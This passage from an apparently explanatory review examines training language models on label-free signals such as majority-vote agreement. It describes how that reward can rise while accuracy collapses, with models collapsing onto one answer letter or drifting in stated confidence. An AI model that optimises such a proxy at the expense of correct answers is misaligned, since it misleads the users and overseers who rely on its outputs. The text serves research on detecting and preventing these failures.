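The high error rate doesn't matter here because the rule only has to predict how the full vote would turn out. If the first 15 answers are all C, another 35 will almost never change the majority, whether or not C is right. The rule could save just as many samples on a model whose self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.50. It would save fewer for someone who would otherwise draw only ten.

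Choosing how a model should reason is harder, because the signal has to predict which method will succeed. Bao and colleagues used token entropy, probability margins and solution length to choose between three ways of reasoning. Qwen3-8B scored 85.6% with this policy and 85.8% when it always used ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

### Why rewarding agreement sharpens a model

Abstaining, routing and adaptive sampling leave the model unchanged. Training changes the very behaviour that the signal measures. In the best-known method, test-time reinforcement learning, each round has four steps:

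1. The model answers a question several times.
2. A program treats the most common answer as correct.
3. Each response earns a reward of 1 if it gives that answer and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Training makes the rewarded responses more likely, and the next round starts from the changed model.

He and colleagues derive what this does to a single question. Training of this kind often includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving too far from a reference model. If the reference is the model at the start of the round and *p* is the probability of its majority answer, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is a new probability *p*′ with

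*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = e^(1/β) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor, and all the other answers shrink in proportion. Suppose a model asked which planet has the shortest day gives Saturn a probability of 0.40 and Jupiter, the right answer, 0.35. With a factor of 2:

| Round | Saturn | Jupiter |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
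| 2 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.05 |

The calculation doesn't use the answer key. If Jupiter had started with 0.40 and Saturn with 0.35, the same arithmetic would have made the model reliably right. Real training moves only part of the way towards *p*′ in each round. He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability still approaches 1 if the majority answer never changes and its probability rises every round.

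The effect of further rounds depends on the reference model. *SIMIT* (2026) shows that if the penalty always uses the original model as its reference, repeating the exact calculation changes nothing after the first round. Jupiter would drop to 0.25 and stay there. A wrong majority then suppresses the right answer, but more rounds alone don't eliminate that answer.

### Accuracy rises, then falls

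Sharpening can raise accuracy at first, because a model whose majority answer is right on most questions will give that answer more often. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, rewarding it for agreeing with its own majority answer. On three competition benchmarks, it at first matched or beat a copy trained on the true answers. Then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Changing the training settings mostly affected when this happened. With the most stable settings they found, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

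To examine the mechanism more closely, they trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, this time rewarding responses to which the model gave a high probability. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the answer that was already most likely more probable.

However, training on one problem also affects others. He and colleagues trained, one at a time, on six problems where the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, and two unseen problems went from wrong to right. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how this can happen. A training step adds up the changes from a batch of problems, and they calculate that a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Wrong majority answers do little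 damage if the changes they produce point in unrelated directions and cancel out.

Their measurements on five models support this. At the start of training, rewarding the majority answer changed the model, on average, in the same direction as rewarding the true answer. Flipping 20% of the true rewards at random also left the direction intact. Flipping the same share according to response length reduced the alignment to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The effect of the errors therefore depends on whether they have something in common.

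On multiple-choice items, a preference for one letter is such a common error. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer 64 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro with a single letter. When they rewarded agreement, the average probability of the model's top letter reached 0.998 within ten steps. In another experiment, they started with a version that gave all ten letters nearly equal probability, rewarded the majority letter, and slowly weakened the part of the training that kept the probabilities spread out. The model came to prefer the same letter on every question. Its average top probability was at least 0.80, but its accuracy was 12%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

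That starting point was artificial, but the result shows that the signal can diverge widely from accuracy. Hwang and Hwang also prove, for a simplified model of training on one question, that encouraging variety equally among all answers can't turn a wrong majority into a right one. On maths problems with free-form answers, a bonus for rare answers kept the right answer among 32 samples on 71% of problems, compared with 56% without the bonus. But single answers were right less often with the bonus (37%) than without it (48%).

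### What prevents the collapse

Training on a small set of problems seems safer. He et al. trained for 600 steps on subsets of different sizes, and the model did not collapse with 32 or 128 problems but did with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32 and 512 problems from three random starting points and got the same result each time. They suggest that a model trained on a small set adjusts to those particular problems without changing its general behaviour. Consistent with this, its outputs moved about half as far from the original model's with 32 problems as with 512.

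In the most striking version, the model's majority answer was initially wrong on almost all 32 problems. After 100 training steps, the majority answers were all wrong and close to unanimous, yet the model had improved on two other maths benchmarks. Anyone using self-consistency to judge the answers to the training problems would have trusted every wrong majority answer.

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that wrong majorities cause the collapse. When they trained three Qwen3 models on majority answers, accuracy rose and then fell, as in He and colleagues' experiments. Training stayed stable when they left out the problems where the majority was wrong. The share of correct majorities was also shrinking before accuracy dropped, which fits a loop where errors in one round make the next round's labels worse.

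This experiment identifies a cause, but leaving out the wrong majorities requires the answer key, so it doesn't provide a label-free remedy. Wang and colleagues' practical method obtains true answers for 20% of the problems, chosen by a classifier, and discards many of the doubtful ones. With this method, Qwen3-4B averaged 37.1% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 32.0% using majority answers alone and 41.1% using true answers for every problem. True answers for a random 20% of the problems hardly helped, giving an average of 32.2%.

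This seems to contradict Wilson and colleagues' finding that wrong majorities cancel out. But they followed training for only 20 steps, and even then the errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, training on majority answers raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true answers raised it to 84.5%. Small errors in the same direction could build up over hundreds of steps, which would reconcile the two studies, though neither tested this directly.

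He et al. measure the timing of the collapse with the "model collapse step", the training step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that the true answers would give. They interpret a late collapse as a sign that the model's confidence and correctness were initially well aligned. Across seven models, a later collapse correlated with a larger gain from ordinary training on true answers. Measuring the collapse step took 5.6 times fewer tokens than running that training.

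They say the measure needs no answer key, but checking whether the rewards are correct requires one. The seven models came from three families, so differences between families could explain much of the relation. A more direct test would compare the collapse step with the AUROC of self-consistency before training. That AUROC takes far less computation and uses the same key.

### Measuring again during training

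A relation between a signal and correctness measured on a fixed model may not hold after training that rewards the signal, and it can disappear before accuracy falls. Suppose a model's majority answer is right on 60 items, each with a self-consistency of 0.9, and wrong on 40, each with a self-consistency of 0.6. The AUROC is 1.00. If training raises every self-consistency value to 1 without changing the majority answers, accuracy stays at 60%, but every pair of right and wrong answers ties, so the AUROC falls to 0.50. The higher average self-consistency shows only that training increased the signal it rewarded.

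A signal can also drift during training that doesn't reward it directly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes runs in which Qwen 2.5 3B's stated confidence settled at about 0.1 for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved, even when the reward depended only on correct answers. The model was apparently using a scale of 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100. A confidence threshold chosen before training would have rejected nearly every answer.

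A model trained to report its own reliability still needs to be checked. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) trained models to predict their own accuracy. On MMLU-Pro and a set of medical questions, their confidence first came to track how consistent their answers were. With more training, it matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but on unseen questions it still tracked consistency more closely than accuracy.

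*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) taught Gemma 3 4B to state the agreement among ten samples as its confidence in a single response. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.77, against 0.70 for entropy from a single response, but the model's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Because its answers had changed, the AUROC may be higher partly because the new mistakes were easier to detect.

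Anyone training on a signal should therefore set aside labelled items that never enter training. At every checkpoint, they can recompute the accuracy, AUROC and error rate above any threshold in use, and stop training when these measures start to worsen. They should also track these measures on a sample of the training items, since He and colleagues' 32 problems show that results on the two groups can move in opposite directions.

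Someone training a model without labels can still catch some failures. He et al. found that rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, and rewarding low entropy led to repetitive text. Tracking response length and repetition catches these problems, and tracking the shares of A, B, C and D catches a collapse onto one letter. Training on majority rewards often fails more gradually, with responses that still look normal, and then only checking against the answer key shows that the model is getting worse.
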